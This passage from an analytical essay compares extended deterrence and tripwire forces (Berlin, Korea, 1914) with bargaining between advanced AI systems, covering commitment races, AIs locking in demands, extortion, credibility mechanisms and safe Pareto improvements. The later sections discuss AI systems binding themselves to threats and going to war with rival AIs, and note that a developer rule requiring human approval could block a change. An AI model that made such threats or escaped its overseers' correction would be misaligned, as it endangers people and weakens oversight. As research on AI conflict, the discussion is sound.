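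The studies also support different explanations of how troops deter. Gartzke and Kagotani think garrisons work mainly as a costly signal of which allies matter most to the defender, and only secondarily by forcing the defender to fight. Frederick and colleagues' results fit the view that an attacker fears forces able to defeat it. Tanks in a neighbouring country seem to deter war, even though their crews would not be killed in the first hours of an attack. But this does not rule out a tripwire effect in Europe, where a Soviet army crossing southern Germany towards France would have run into the American divisions there. Heavy forces are also slow and expensive to move, so sending them is a stronger sign of commitment as well as a stronger defence.

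### Sending troops once a crisis has begun

Frederick and colleagues also examined 259 international crises since the Second World War. In 21 of them, the United States rushed forces to support the threatened state. About two-thirds of all the crises led to serious clashes or war, but only a little more than a quarter of those 21 did. No crisis escalated after the United States sent ground troops, and only one did after it sent land-based aircraft.

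These figures probably make the deployments look more effective than they were. Frederick and colleagues counted a deployment only if it arrived before serious violence began, so a crisis that turned violent within days usually could not count as one with American support. This matters most for ground troops, which take longest to arrive. The American divisions that reached Korea in July 1950, for example, were too late to count. The study also had too few deployments to use propensity scores.

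States that got American help were no more likely to achieve their aims in the crisis. The troops may have helped to preserve the status quo, but they did not get those states better terms. This is roughly what one would expect from Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence.

The best evidence about motives comes from Iraq, where Frederick and colleagues could use captured records. When Saddam Hussein moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, the United States hurried forces to the Gulf, and Iraq then pulled back. His government seems to have taken the ground troops especially seriously because, unlike air strikes, they could have overthrown it, a fear that has little to do with how many American soldiers might die.

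### Nuclear weapons on an ally's soil

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser used data on disputes from 1950 to 2000 to test whether a nuclear power can strengthen a guarantee by putting nuclear weapons in the country it protects. They treated a defence pact as a way for the nuclear power to tie its hands, and the weapons as a sunk cost. A pact with a nuclear power was associated with fewer disputes, but putting weapons on the ally's territory added no detectable benefit.

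If this is right, the thousands of American warheads in Europe did less to deter the Soviet Union than the treaty did, although they may still have reassured the allies. The finding also supports the view that governments deter better by binding themselves to act than by spending money. But the United States put many of these weapons in exposed countries such as West Germany, Turkey and South Korea, and the danger those countries faced may have hidden the weapons' effect. The pacts, on the other hand, may look more effective than they were, because nuclear powers mostly promise to defend countries they already care about. The study's evidence that the weapons made no large difference is stronger than its evidence that the promise did.

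Slack objects that the weapons were not only a sunk cost, because using them would have risked all-out nuclear war almost automatically, whereas ordinary troops can fight an invader without taking that step. He reports that Fuhrmann and Sechser found no significant effect from ordinary troops abroad either. He also cites Carla Martinez Machain and T. Clifton Morgan, who found that American deployments did not make a host less likely to be the target of a dispute or a war, and that hosts were more likely to start disputes.

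Slack's main complaint about such studies is that they lump different troops together, counting a supply clerk far from the border the same as an infantryman in the path of an invasion. This may not matter much if troops deter because they are expensive to deploy, but it matters a great deal if they deter because they are in an invader's way. Frederick and colleagues partly answer him by separating types of force. They also ran what they call tripwire models, which count every deployment above a minimum size the same, so that 10,000 light troops are equal to 100,000. These models can therefore show whether extra troops add anything, but not whether a garrison the size of Berlin's would be enough.

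### The case for small conventional tripwires

In Slack's own theory, a small force can deter a conventional invasion under two conditions. One is nationalism in the country that sent it. Killing the soldiers makes that country's public so angry that its government has to honour its promise, and since nationalism exists everywhere, the attacker can foresee this. The other is the capacity to escalate by sending a much larger force after the fighting starts. The attacker must then expect either to lose what it has taken or to get stuck in a long war. Survey experiments on attacked garrisons give only modest support to the first condition.

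This conflicts with the older view, which Reiter and Poast share, that troops deter by making a quick victory unlikely. An attacker also knows where a small garrison is and can plan around it, and may doubt that distant reinforcements will come. Slack agrees that tripwires do not stop a determined opponent from using subversion or other pressure short of open war. He also thinks deterrence requires strength, but that the strength can arrive later. He argues that an attacker who can seize a country in three days should still hold back if it expects an army to retake it in three months. Reiter and Poast think the attacker would bet on keeping what it had seized.

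The dissertation is meant to develop a theory, using cases that Slack picked for their contrasts. Chad is the most informative case because French troops came and went several times. They left in 1980, and by the end of that year Libya had helped its Chadian allies take the capital. In 1983 France sent about 3,000 soldiers and drew a line across the middle of the country. Libya kept the north but did not send its army across the line. France and Libya agreed to withdraw in 1984, but many Libyan soldiers stayed. After another offensive in 1986, France came back, this time relying mainly on aircraft.

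The sequence resembles Korea's and also has more than one explanation. Three thousand French soldiers with modern jets were a serious opponent for a Libyan force operating far from home across the Sahara. Libya may have feared losing a battle, in which case the French were more than a tripwire.

Slack uses Cyprus as an example of a tripwire that failed because the defender could not escalate. Britain had guaranteed the island's independence in 1960 and kept two military bases there. Turkey invaded in July 1974, attacked again in August and ended up with more than a third of the island. Slack's explanation is reasonable, but the Turkish army landed in the north and stayed clear of the British bases in the south, so the case is better evidence of how an attacker plans around a garrison than of what happens when it attacks one.

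He uses Taiwan to ask whether ships and aircraft can serve as tripwires even though they can leave. In 1958 the American navy escorted supply convoys most of the way to Quemoy, and China shelled the island but avoided firing on the American ships. This fits the theory well and is an exception to Frederick and colleagues' finding of little evidence that mobile forces deter attacks. But American officials had also discussed using nuclear weapons against China, so the case can't isolate the effect of conventional forces.

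A proper test of Slack's theory would compare small garrisons whose governments could quickly send a large army with equally small garrisons whose governments could not. The statistical studies do not separate the two groups. Berlin would be hard to place in either, since the United States had a large army in West Germany but little prospect of fighting its way through to the city.

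## When binding commitments keep the peace and when they spread war

The fourth premise was that the peace was worth the risk. A government that has bound itself to fight will find it harder to stay out of any war that breaks out, and people who think this risk is too great usually cite the outbreak of war in 1914.

### Fewer attacks and worse wars

In the worked example, the defender loses 10 if it yields and 100 if it fights a war. Suppose a defender with no commitment has a 30 per cent chance of being attacked at some point in forty years, and would yield if attacked. Its expected loss is 3. A defender bound to fight loses 100 if attacked, so the commitment reduces its expected loss only if it cuts the chance of attack below 3 per cent, which means preventing more than nine in ten attacks. If the loss from war is 10,000, which is closer to what a nuclear war would have meant, the commitment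 has to cut the chance below 0.03 per cent, which means preventing more than 999 in every 1,000 attacks.

The answer also depends on how much the defender would lose by yielding, and on whether it would really yield.

| Cost of yielding | Cost of war | What the defender would do without a commitment | Binding pays if the chance of attack falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Yield | 3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | Yield | 0.03% |
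| 1,000 | 10,000 | Yield | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | Fight half the time | 16.5% |
| 10 | 100 | Fight every time | 30% |

Losing West Germany would have hurt the United States far more than losing West Berlin, so a risk that was too high to take for West Berlin might have been acceptable for West Germany. A defender that would fight anyway loses nothing by binding itself to fight, and it benefits if this makes an attack less likely. The United States was in that position in 1950, because it would fight for South Korea if the North attacked, although its leaders did not know this beforehand.

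Binding commitments can also lead to war by accident, and the same limits apply to the total chance of war from any cause. We cannot tell from forty years of peace whether the risk was below those limits. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of forty years without war is 96 per cent, but the 4 per cent chance of war exceeds the limit in the first row of the table. We would need nearly four thousand years of peace to be 95 per cent confident that the risk over forty years was below 3 per cent.

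Reiter thinks the major Cold War crises were much less dangerous than people believe. He finds that governments have almost never stumbled into war by accident, especially since 1945, and partly credits aerial reconnaissance and better communications. His finding is reassuring about crises between governments that could see and talk to each other, but almost no accidental wars in about eighty years is still compatible with a yearly risk of one or two per cent.

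Some of the risk would have existed without any promises to allies. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system, and officers needed several minutes to confirm that it was false. Each superpower would have watched for the other's missiles even if West Berlin had not existed. The guarantees added the risk of armed clashes in Germany and of exercises like Able Archer that a nervous opponent could misread. No one has a good estimate of how much risk they added, so the fourth premise remains unproven.

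### 1914 as a war that commitments spread

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. In early July Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, a promise now known as the blank cheque. Zagare, in *After Sarajevo*, asks why Germany would hand control of an important part of its foreign policy to a weaker power. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia. Germany's plan for war with Russia began with an attack on Russia's ally France, through neutral Belgium. When German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, Britain declared war on Germany.

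Germany had no other plan by then, because its general staff had stopped updating its plan for an offensive in the east the year before. On 1 August a misunderstood message from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral if Germany left France alone. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army against Russia, but Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it could not be done.

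Political scientists trace this rigidity to a belief that whoever attacked first would win. Van Evera (1984) calls it the "cult of the offensive" and considers it a principal cause of the war. Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue that the belief also produced unconditional alliances. A government that expects wars to end quickly cannot wait to see how its ally does, because the ally may lose within weeks. Scholars call the result chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together.

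Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, argues that governments had not lost control. No treaty required any of them to go to war. Germany had to help Austria-Hungary only against an unprovoked attack, and Italy, a member of the same alliance, used that condition to stay out. Only France and Russia had clearly promised each other to mobilise if one of their opponents did. Austria's chief of staff had demanded war for years without getting it, and generals elsewhere got their way only after the politicians had decided. The Kaiser and the tsar both rejected war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them to accept it.

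Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, similarly denies that loyalty to allies caused the war. Christensen and Snyder reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain only why the war spread across the continent, not why it began. This narrower claim holds up fairly well against Herwig's evidence. Leaders did choose in 1914, but earlier decisions had narrowed their options. The Kaiser, for example, could still have refused to fight, but he could no longer have fought only Russia.

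### 1914 as a failure to commit

Others blame the war on too little commitment. Britain had friendly understandings with France and Russia but no obligation to fight for them, and its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, spent most of July 1914 trying to mediate. David Lloyd George, a Cabinet colleague, later wrote that the outcome would have been different if Grey had warned Germany in time. Bromund draws the same lesson for modern policy in *Fight hard to deter, or prepare for a fight*, arguing that Britain would not commit itself firmly in 1914 and got deterrence right only in the Cold War, together with the United States.

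But German leaders already expected Britain to fight. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, shows that London had warned them in 1912 and that their own ambassador repeated the warning in July 1914. They hoped he was wrong, but their decisions did not depend on it. The Kaiser had told his British hosts in 1911 that he saw no use in landing "your 50,000 men anywhere" when the continental armies had millions.

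Mombauer's evidence is strong, though it applies better to the generals than to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. When Grey told the ambassador on 29 July not to count on British neutrality, Bethmann Hollweg sent telegrams to Vienna that night urging it to accept mediation. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia the day before. A blunt warning in the first days of July might have made him less willing to issue the blank cheque.

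### British troops in Belgium

The idea of a tripwire predates 1914. According to a well-known story, a British general asked the French general Ferdinand Foch for the smallest British force that would help France. Foch asked for one soldier and promised to make sure he was killed. In *A Single British Soldier*, Joffe concludes that a guarantor must bind itself by putting its own forces in danger.

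Reiter and Poast think that Foch's soldier would have achieved nothing, but that a real British army in Belgium might have prevented the war. Germany had to beat France before Russia was ready, and Moltke reckoned that attacking France without going through Belgium would lose Germany three months. To go through Belgium, his armies first had to take Liège and its ring of twelve forts. In 1913 the Belgian chief of staff estimated that defending Liège would take 60,000 men, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans came. Two of the six infantry divisions in Britain's expeditionary force would have filled the gap. Alfred von Schlieffen, who had devised the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would certainly succeed against the Belgians alone but would be very difficult if the British army was there.

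A token British force would only have confirmed what the German generals already assumed, that Britain would enter the war. They were counting on British troops arriving too late. On this account, Britain faced the same problem in 1914 as the United States did in Korea in 1950, when Stalin hoped to win before reinforcements could land.

But Britain could hardly have sent those divisions. Belgium was neutral by treaty and meant to stay neutral. When a British attaché suggested in 1912 that Britain might land troops without waiting for an invitation, the Belgian chief of staff objected. The British Cabinet would have objected too. According to History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain’s Entry into World War I*, most of the Cabinet and most of the governing Liberal Party favoured neutrality. Mombauer counts only two ministers, Grey and Winston Churchill, who supported intervention by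 29 July.

Reiter and Poast also imagine a different British deployment but assume that the German plan would have stayed the same. With a few years' notice, German planners could have routed the attack through the Netherlands as well, as Schlieffen had once intended, or returned to preparing an offensive against Russia. In the second case, Belgium might have escaped invasion, but Germany and Russia could still have gone to war, and France had promised to support Russia.

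British troops near the German border might even have made the war start sooner. Defense Priorities (2025) points out that a state which expects to be attacked whatever it does may strike first in desperation. Many German leaders expected to lose a later war, because Russia would finish rearming in about 1917. Mombauer describes near panic in Berlin in the spring of 1914 over rumours of secret naval talks between Britain and Russia. British divisions moving into Liège would have been far more alarming, and Germany would have had most reason to strike while they were still arriving.

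The counterfactual is therefore better as an account of what German generals feared, which was delay, than as a policy Britain could have followed. The generals may also have been harder to deter than it assumes. On 4 August Erich von Falkenhayn, the war minister, remarked that even if Germany went under, "still it was beautiful".

### What separates the cases

The commitments that kept the peace mostly protected the status quo. Western troops in Berlin and American divisions in Korea after 1953 defended territory that the other side had only to leave alone. In July 1914, however, Germany backed a demand for change, as Austria-Hungary had given Serbia 48 hours to accept terms that included letting Austrian officials work on Serbian soil. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, found a similar difference when he sorted 319 alliance commitments made between 1816 and 2000. A country whose ally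 had pledged to support it even in a war it started had a 2.2 per cent chance each year of beginning a dispute with a given rival, compared with 0.63 per cent for a country without an alliance. But protecting the status quo did not always prevent war. The great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and this did not keep it safe in 1914. Demands do not always lead to war either, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. Benson found no link between conflict and pacts that made one specific demand, although he had very few to study.

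In Berlin the trigger, an attack on Western soldiers, was also public and unmistakable. In Benson's data, pacts that applied only after an attack were associated with 18 per cent fewer disputes, and pacts that let the allies act before one with 25 per cent more. When a great power protected a small country, pacts that applied only after an attack were associated with 39 per cent fewer violent attacks. The wording may not have caused the difference, since governments may sign the broader pacts because they already expect a war, as Britain did with Poland a week before the German invasion of 1939. A clear promise also failed to deter Hitler, who invaded Poland even though Britain had publicly guaranteed its independence that March. South Korea was not invaded a second time, although the American promise to it was vague.

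A commitment ought to work better if a rival knows about it before acting, but the rival may simply plan around it. The East Germans could watch the garrison in Berlin training, whereas the blank cheque was private, and Moltke kept his plan to rush Liège so secret that Bethmann Hollweg seems to have learned of it only on 31 July. The alliance between France and Russia was no secret, but Germany planned to invade France because it knew that war with one would mean war with both, and that plan made the war larger.

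The Cold War also had fewer great powers to keep track of. According to E-International Relations' summary of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, a superpower does not depend on its allies for its security, so they cannot drag it into a war. Germany in 1914, by contrast, thought Austria-Hungary was its only reliable ally. Khrushchev was able to refuse Ulbricht, which fits Waltz's argument. But Kim Il Sung did persuade Stalin to back his war, and Europe, with its many great powers, got through two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913 without a general war.

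Time to think may matter more than the number of powers. Western plans for a blocked road to Berlin had several stages, with a decision by governments at each. In 1914, the German plan put troops into Belgium within days of mobilisation, and the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose fifteen to twenty kilometres of territory for every day it delayed mobilising. But leaders who have time to stop may not want to. Five weeks passed between the assassination and the invasion of Belgium, and people made every important decision during that time. The peace also held in the late 1950s, even though NATO planned to use nuclear weapons almost at once in a general war.

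Governments in the Cold War could also revise their commitments in peacetime. NATO gave up immediate nuclear retaliation in 1967, and the United States took a division out of Korea in 1971, and neither change led to an attack. Germany, by contrast, went into 1914 with a single plan that it could no longer change. But the freedom to revise commitments also allowed the United States to leave Korea in 1949, a year before the invasion, and allowed Germany to give Austria-Hungary the blank cheque after holding it back during the Balkan wars.

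None of these features separates the peaceful cases cleanly from the others, and there are too few cases to say which features mattered most. Historians disagree even about the single case of 1914. The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that war was already likely by the time of the assassination, given the alliances and what each government wanted. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on the war's origins, scholars still cannot say what the leaders of 1914 should have done to avoid it.

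### The best case for binding and the best case for flexibility

The Cold War cases limit the warning from 1914 without contradicting it. The United States committed itself to defending particular places, and an enemy could avoid war by staying out of them. The United States did not promise to support whatever its allies decided to do, and the Senate was careful not to make Syngman Rhee such a promise. Germany made Austria-Hungary that kind of promise in 1914.

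The case for binding commitments is strongest when a government would fight anyway but its opponent doubts it, or when the government has not considered the question and would decide to fight only after an invasion. Troops on the front line can then prevent a war that neither side would have wanted if it had known what was coming. They deter best if they can also hold out against an attack. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, a study of 58 cases in which a state tried to protect another, found that deterrence worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. The 300,000 American soldiers in Europe whom Joffe credits with keeping the peace made it hard both for their government to stay out of a war and for the Soviet Union to win one quickly.

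The case for flexibility is strongest when war would be catastrophic. Suppose again that the defender loses 10 by yielding and 10,000 by going to war, but that an attack would bring only a one-in-a-hundred chance of war. The defender then loses about 110 on average if attacked, so the commitment is worthwhile if it brings the chance of attack below about 2.7 per cent. A defender bound to certain war would have to bring it below 0.03 per cent. A one-in-a-hundred chance of war is still enough to deter an attacker who would lose at least 99 times more in a war than they hoped to gain, as the Soviet Union would have in a nuclear war over Berlin.

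Flexibility also lets a government match an opponent's restraint. In the same 58 cases, deterrence succeeded more often when the defender answered the other side's diplomatic and military moves in kind. The American tanks at Checkpoint Charlie could withdraw after the Soviet tanks did because the Western commitment to Berlin did not require them to stay.

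## What the record implies for bargaining between AI systems

The fifth premise was that AI bargaining resembles the Cold War cases closely enough for their lesson to apply. Most writers on AI commitments start from game theory and say little about Berlin or Korea. When they discuss the Cold War, they focus mainly on its nuclear forces and treaties. The comparisons with garrisons and guarantees are therefore inferences from the history, and these writers might not accept all of them.

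### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face the same pressure to commit first, because an agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will bully anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to anyone who won't.

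The race also discourages thinking, because each agent gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. The agents would do better as a group if they first learned about the world and each other. An AI that will one day be much wiser than people may therefore bind itself before it has gained that wisdom. Kokotajlo was not certain that this was a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

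The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda of April 2026 describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. The agenda gives no payoffs, so suppose the resource is worth 100 to each AI. Two flexible AIs split it evenly, and a flexible AI gives in to one that has locked in. If both have locked in, neither successor can back down, and they fight a war that leaves each with −50.

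| | B locks in 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60% | A −50, B −50 | A 60, B 40 |
| A stays flexible | A 40, B 60 | A 50, B 50 |

An AI that locks in gains 10 if its rival is flexible and loses 90 if its rival has locked in too. The attacker in the worked example had the same stakes, so the same threshold applies. An AI should lock in if it thinks the chance that its rival does so is below one in ten. If each AI puts this chance at 5 per cent, both lock in and war is certain.

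Game theorists usually assume an equilibrium, in which each side's estimate of the other is correct. In the equilibrium where both AIs behave alike, each locks in one time in ten, and they fight only one time in a hundred. DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs will reach an equilibrium, and considers this choice one of the most important starting points for a good theory (*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, 2026). That seems right for two AIs that bargain only once over something very valuable, since they would have no earlier rounds in which to correct their estimates.

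Faster verification makes it less likely that two AI systems will both commit before either can see the other's commitment. If each commits at a random moment within a hundred days, the chance of this is 19 per cent when checking takes ten days and about 2 per cent when it takes one. But if both rush to commit in the first hour, even a one-day check is too slow.

### Why an AI or its developers might lock in a demand

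An AI could promise to demand 60 per cent unless its rival has made an incompatible commitment. But the agenda explains that a rival that knows the demand is revocable can exploit this by demanding more, so the AI may stick with an unconditional demand.

An AI may prefer not to know what its rival has committed to. In DiGiovanni's model, an AI can block itself from learning this, to show the rival that committing early won't influence it. He points out that this is risky because the rival might do the same.

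Developers could cause a lock-in without thinking about bargaining. In the agenda's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not switch to a less destructive way of bargaining that required one. Developers who foresaw this case could have written an exception for it.

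*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that AIs would not need to hurry, because an AI only has to settle its own commitment before it looks at its rival's. It can also limit the damage from small clashes. Suppose two AIs each demand 51 per cent of a pie, and each destroys some of the other's share in proportion to how far its own share falls short of its demand. They end up with 47 per cent each, which is much better than a war.

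The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI seems to gain by making an exception for rivals that committed stubbornly before they could know about the exception. But if AIs make that exception, rivals again benefit from hasty, stubborn commitments. The objection doesn't refute the idea of proportionate punishment, which is close to Schelling's view that the best threat is the smallest one that deters.

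### How an AI system could bind itself

An AI's commitment works only if others believe it. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a taxonomy of ways advanced AIs might make their commitments credible.

| Mechanism | How it would make a commitment believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each AI inspects the other's code or inner workings | The AIs may be too complex to read |
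| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system, which the AIs build together, checks their intentions | It may cost more than the bargains are worth |
| Network of trust | Two AIs that cannot read each other rely on a third that both can trust | The necessary links may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds predictably to events | It is inflexible and can respond to a false alarm |
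| Delegation | An AI hands the bargaining to an agent with different goals | The agent may be just as hard to read |
| Reputation | Breaking a promise spoils later bargains | One very large bargain may matter more than all the later ones |

Leskelä doubts that AIs will easily understand each other. Developers train modern systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and the result may be as opaque as a brain. Biologists still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. People share an evolutionary history that helps them judge one another's honesty, but two AIs from different developers might have nothing similar. Early AIs could therefore be bad at making believable commitments while outperforming people at almost everything else. Their successors might redesign themselves to be easier to understand.

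She also suggests that promises to cooperate may be easier to verify than threats. Verification often takes work from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. A kidnapper cannot easily hire a lawyer to draw up a contract that obliges him to kill the hostage. Crude automatic devices are an exception, because the target can understand them without help.

This is mostly good, because it makes extortion harder. But a commitment to resist is also a threat, and an attacker may not bother to study it. The Berlin garrison avoided this problem because anyone could see the soldiers and understand what attacking them would mean. An AI that wanted an equally obvious tripwire might have to use a crude automatic device, which could misfire. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons.

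### Where the record favours binding

The Cold War record best supports an AI binding itself to resist an attack when it would probably resist anyway. In the spring of 1950, even Truman did not know that he would fight for South Korea, and Stalin had to guess. An AI could avoid this uncertainty by settling its policy in advance and letting others inspect it. If the inspection is reliable, a rival can learn what the AI will do. Even a rather unreliable inspection might be enough, because a small chance of war can deter.

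A commitment to refuse extortion can work the same way. If carrying out a threat would leave the extorter worse off and the target will never give in, the extorter gains nothing by making the threat. The target has to make its refusal credible to the extorter before the extorter commits to the threat.

AIs might also deal better with salami tactics, a series of small steps that are each too minor to be worth a war. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares AI systems built to retaliate with "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, but predicts that the AI version would be far less crude because it could answer a small violation with a proportionate response. A tripwire force lacks that option. If an AI reliably imposed a small penalty for every small step, a rival would have nothing to gain from taking them.

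Binding commitments can also make an AI's restraint believable. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers a user who chooses an AI whose rules limit what it may do on her behalf. Those limits can make her cooperation credible to someone who knows nothing about her and has promised nothing in return. This works only if the other party knows which AI it is dealing with, as it would if firms disclosed the systems their agents run on.

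### Where the comparison breaks down

American presidents kept some choice, so the Cold War cannot show that it is safe to remove choice altogether, as both AIs do in the 60 per cent example. Kennedy and Khrushchev could withdraw their tanks from Checkpoint Charlie, but nobody can call off two successors that are bound to demand 60 per cent, and the successors have no reason to talk.

Kokotajlo expects AIs to find devastating commitments easier to make than people do, since an AI might only have to change its code. He also thinks that reputation may restrain them less and that some may be harder to retaliate against. He was making predictions about systems that did not yet exist. If Leskelä is right about opacity, some AIs might bind themselves without being able to prove it. That would be worse than either full transparency or no commitment, because the rival would not be deterred and the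 AI would still have to fight.

In Berlin everyone knew what would count as an attack, but two AIs may disagree about this. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, discover the difference, and go to war.

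The two rules can lead to very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 computers. A can use all of them, while B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because 50 times 50 is the largest product available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A follows the second rule and B the first, A thinks 67 is its fair share, and B thinks A is trying to take 17 computers from it. Each AI sees its own commitment as defensive, but the two can't both be met, because together they demand more than 100 computers.

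DiGiovanni's examples of what AIs might bargain over include computing power, legal settlements and the goals of a successor they train together. Most of these have no existing division for a commitment to defend, as a garrison defends a border. A locked-in demand for 60 per cent of something nobody yet owns is more like Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia than the defence of West Berlin, because the other side must accept new terms to avoid a fight.

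The fifth premise therefore holds only for some kinds of AI bargaining. If two AIs already control separate resources, agree on the boundary and can see each other's commitments, a promise to defend that boundary resembles the Western promise to defend Berlin. The resemblance is much weaker if they are dividing something new. In that case, they might do better to agree on a boundary first and then bind themselves to defend it.

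### Conditional commitments and delays

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of commitment without the rigid demands by making one AI's commitment depend on the other's. For instance, an AI could promise to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same rule. But a conditional commitment may not be peaceful. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI called Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise, she insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

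An AI can also commit to part of its policy and leave the rest for later. DiGiovanni mentions publishing strong norms of impartial bargaining in a document that others can audit, or handing later decisions to a successor trained in a particular way. The AI can then wait to choose its demand until it has learned more. Kennedy did much the same over Berlin when he named his three essentials but did not say how he would respond.

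A delay before commitments become binding would also help. Both AIs could record their demands in a shared register that treats each demand as provisional for a week. If both demanded 60 per cent, the AI that registered second could still withdraw and take 40 instead of −50. The rules would have to stop either AI from proving early that it will not withdraw, or the AIs would race to prove that instead of racing to commit. An AI could also bind itself outside the register, so the scheme works only if others take outside commitments less seriously. The Western plans for a blocked road to Berlin had similar pauses.

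### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave them all better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties do not have to agree on a fair division, or even on what would have happened without the change.

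The agenda's clearest example is simulated conflict. The AIs bargain as they would have done anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its outcome. Suppose that in the 60 per cent example, each AI has an even chance of winning the whole resource in a real war but loses 100 in the fighting. Each then gets −50 on average, as in the table. A simulated war does almost no damage, so each gets 50 on average. Simulation therefore leaves each AI 100 better off on average if they would have fought, and changes nothing if they would have settled.

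The main difficulty is that taking part can raise demands. With these figures, conceding still brings only 40, so a clash is now better than giving in, and both AIs have good reason to demand 60 per cent or more. An AI that expects this will not want to take part. Researchers on the agenda are therefore looking for ways to keep demands from rising when AIs take part. One condition is that an AI must demand the same whether or not its rival takes part. A stricter one is that it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its rival would refuse. An AI that always demands 60 per cent, but would have chosen 50 if it had expected a real war, meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

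*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a more modest fallback. If bargaining fails, neither AI ends up worse off than if it had conceded. In the example, each would get 40 and 20 would be wasted. An AI would then gain nothing by clashing with a locked-in rival rather than conceding, but it would lose nothing either, so the condition on demands still matters. According to the agenda, the argument also requires that AIs can verify how a rival's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and that they do not think rivals who opt out will bargain harder against them.

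The improvement can be much smaller than replacing a war with a simulation. In another of the agenda's examples, A demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They keep these demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using the device, so they may still fight but won't destroy the world.

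Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace the real contest with what they call a token game. Each player writes down a move that means nothing in itself, and both have committed to act on the result in a particular way. In their version of Chicken, one player can also concede completely, which gives the other player 8 and the conceding player nothing. Nobody would choose this voluntarily, but the players can commit to using it and then share the 8.

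| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same choices on a smaller scale and should play the same way. If they do, neither can lose from the change, and at least one always gains. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) applies the idea to two countries that claim the same seaway, using commitments that outsiders can check afterwards.

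Often more than one safe improvement is available, and each player may prefer a different one. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, since the players could disagree about the payments too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of its research lists the difficulty of choosing as one of three obstacles. The other two are the temptation to demand more and the wish to look aggressive by refusing to take part.

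Simulated conflict has practical difficulties too. The simulation would have to be accurate, so both sides might have to reveal weapons and plans they would rather hide. The loser would also have to give up something it could still fight for. It is hard to imagine Khrushchev or Kennedy handing over Berlin because of a war game's result. AIs might manage it, but only with a commitment to the procedure about as binding as the commitment to a share that caused the trouble in the 60 per cent example.

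Even so, waiting is not always safe. The agenda warns that AIs might adopt these methods only after a conflict has begun, and that a campaign against hasty commitments could delay useful ones. Timing matters most for surrogate goals. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI gives its successor an extra, harmless goal and makes it care slightly more about that goal than about the original one, so that extorters threaten the harmless goal instead. This arguably works only if the AI does it before making any other bargaining commitment.

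### Governments that promise restraint

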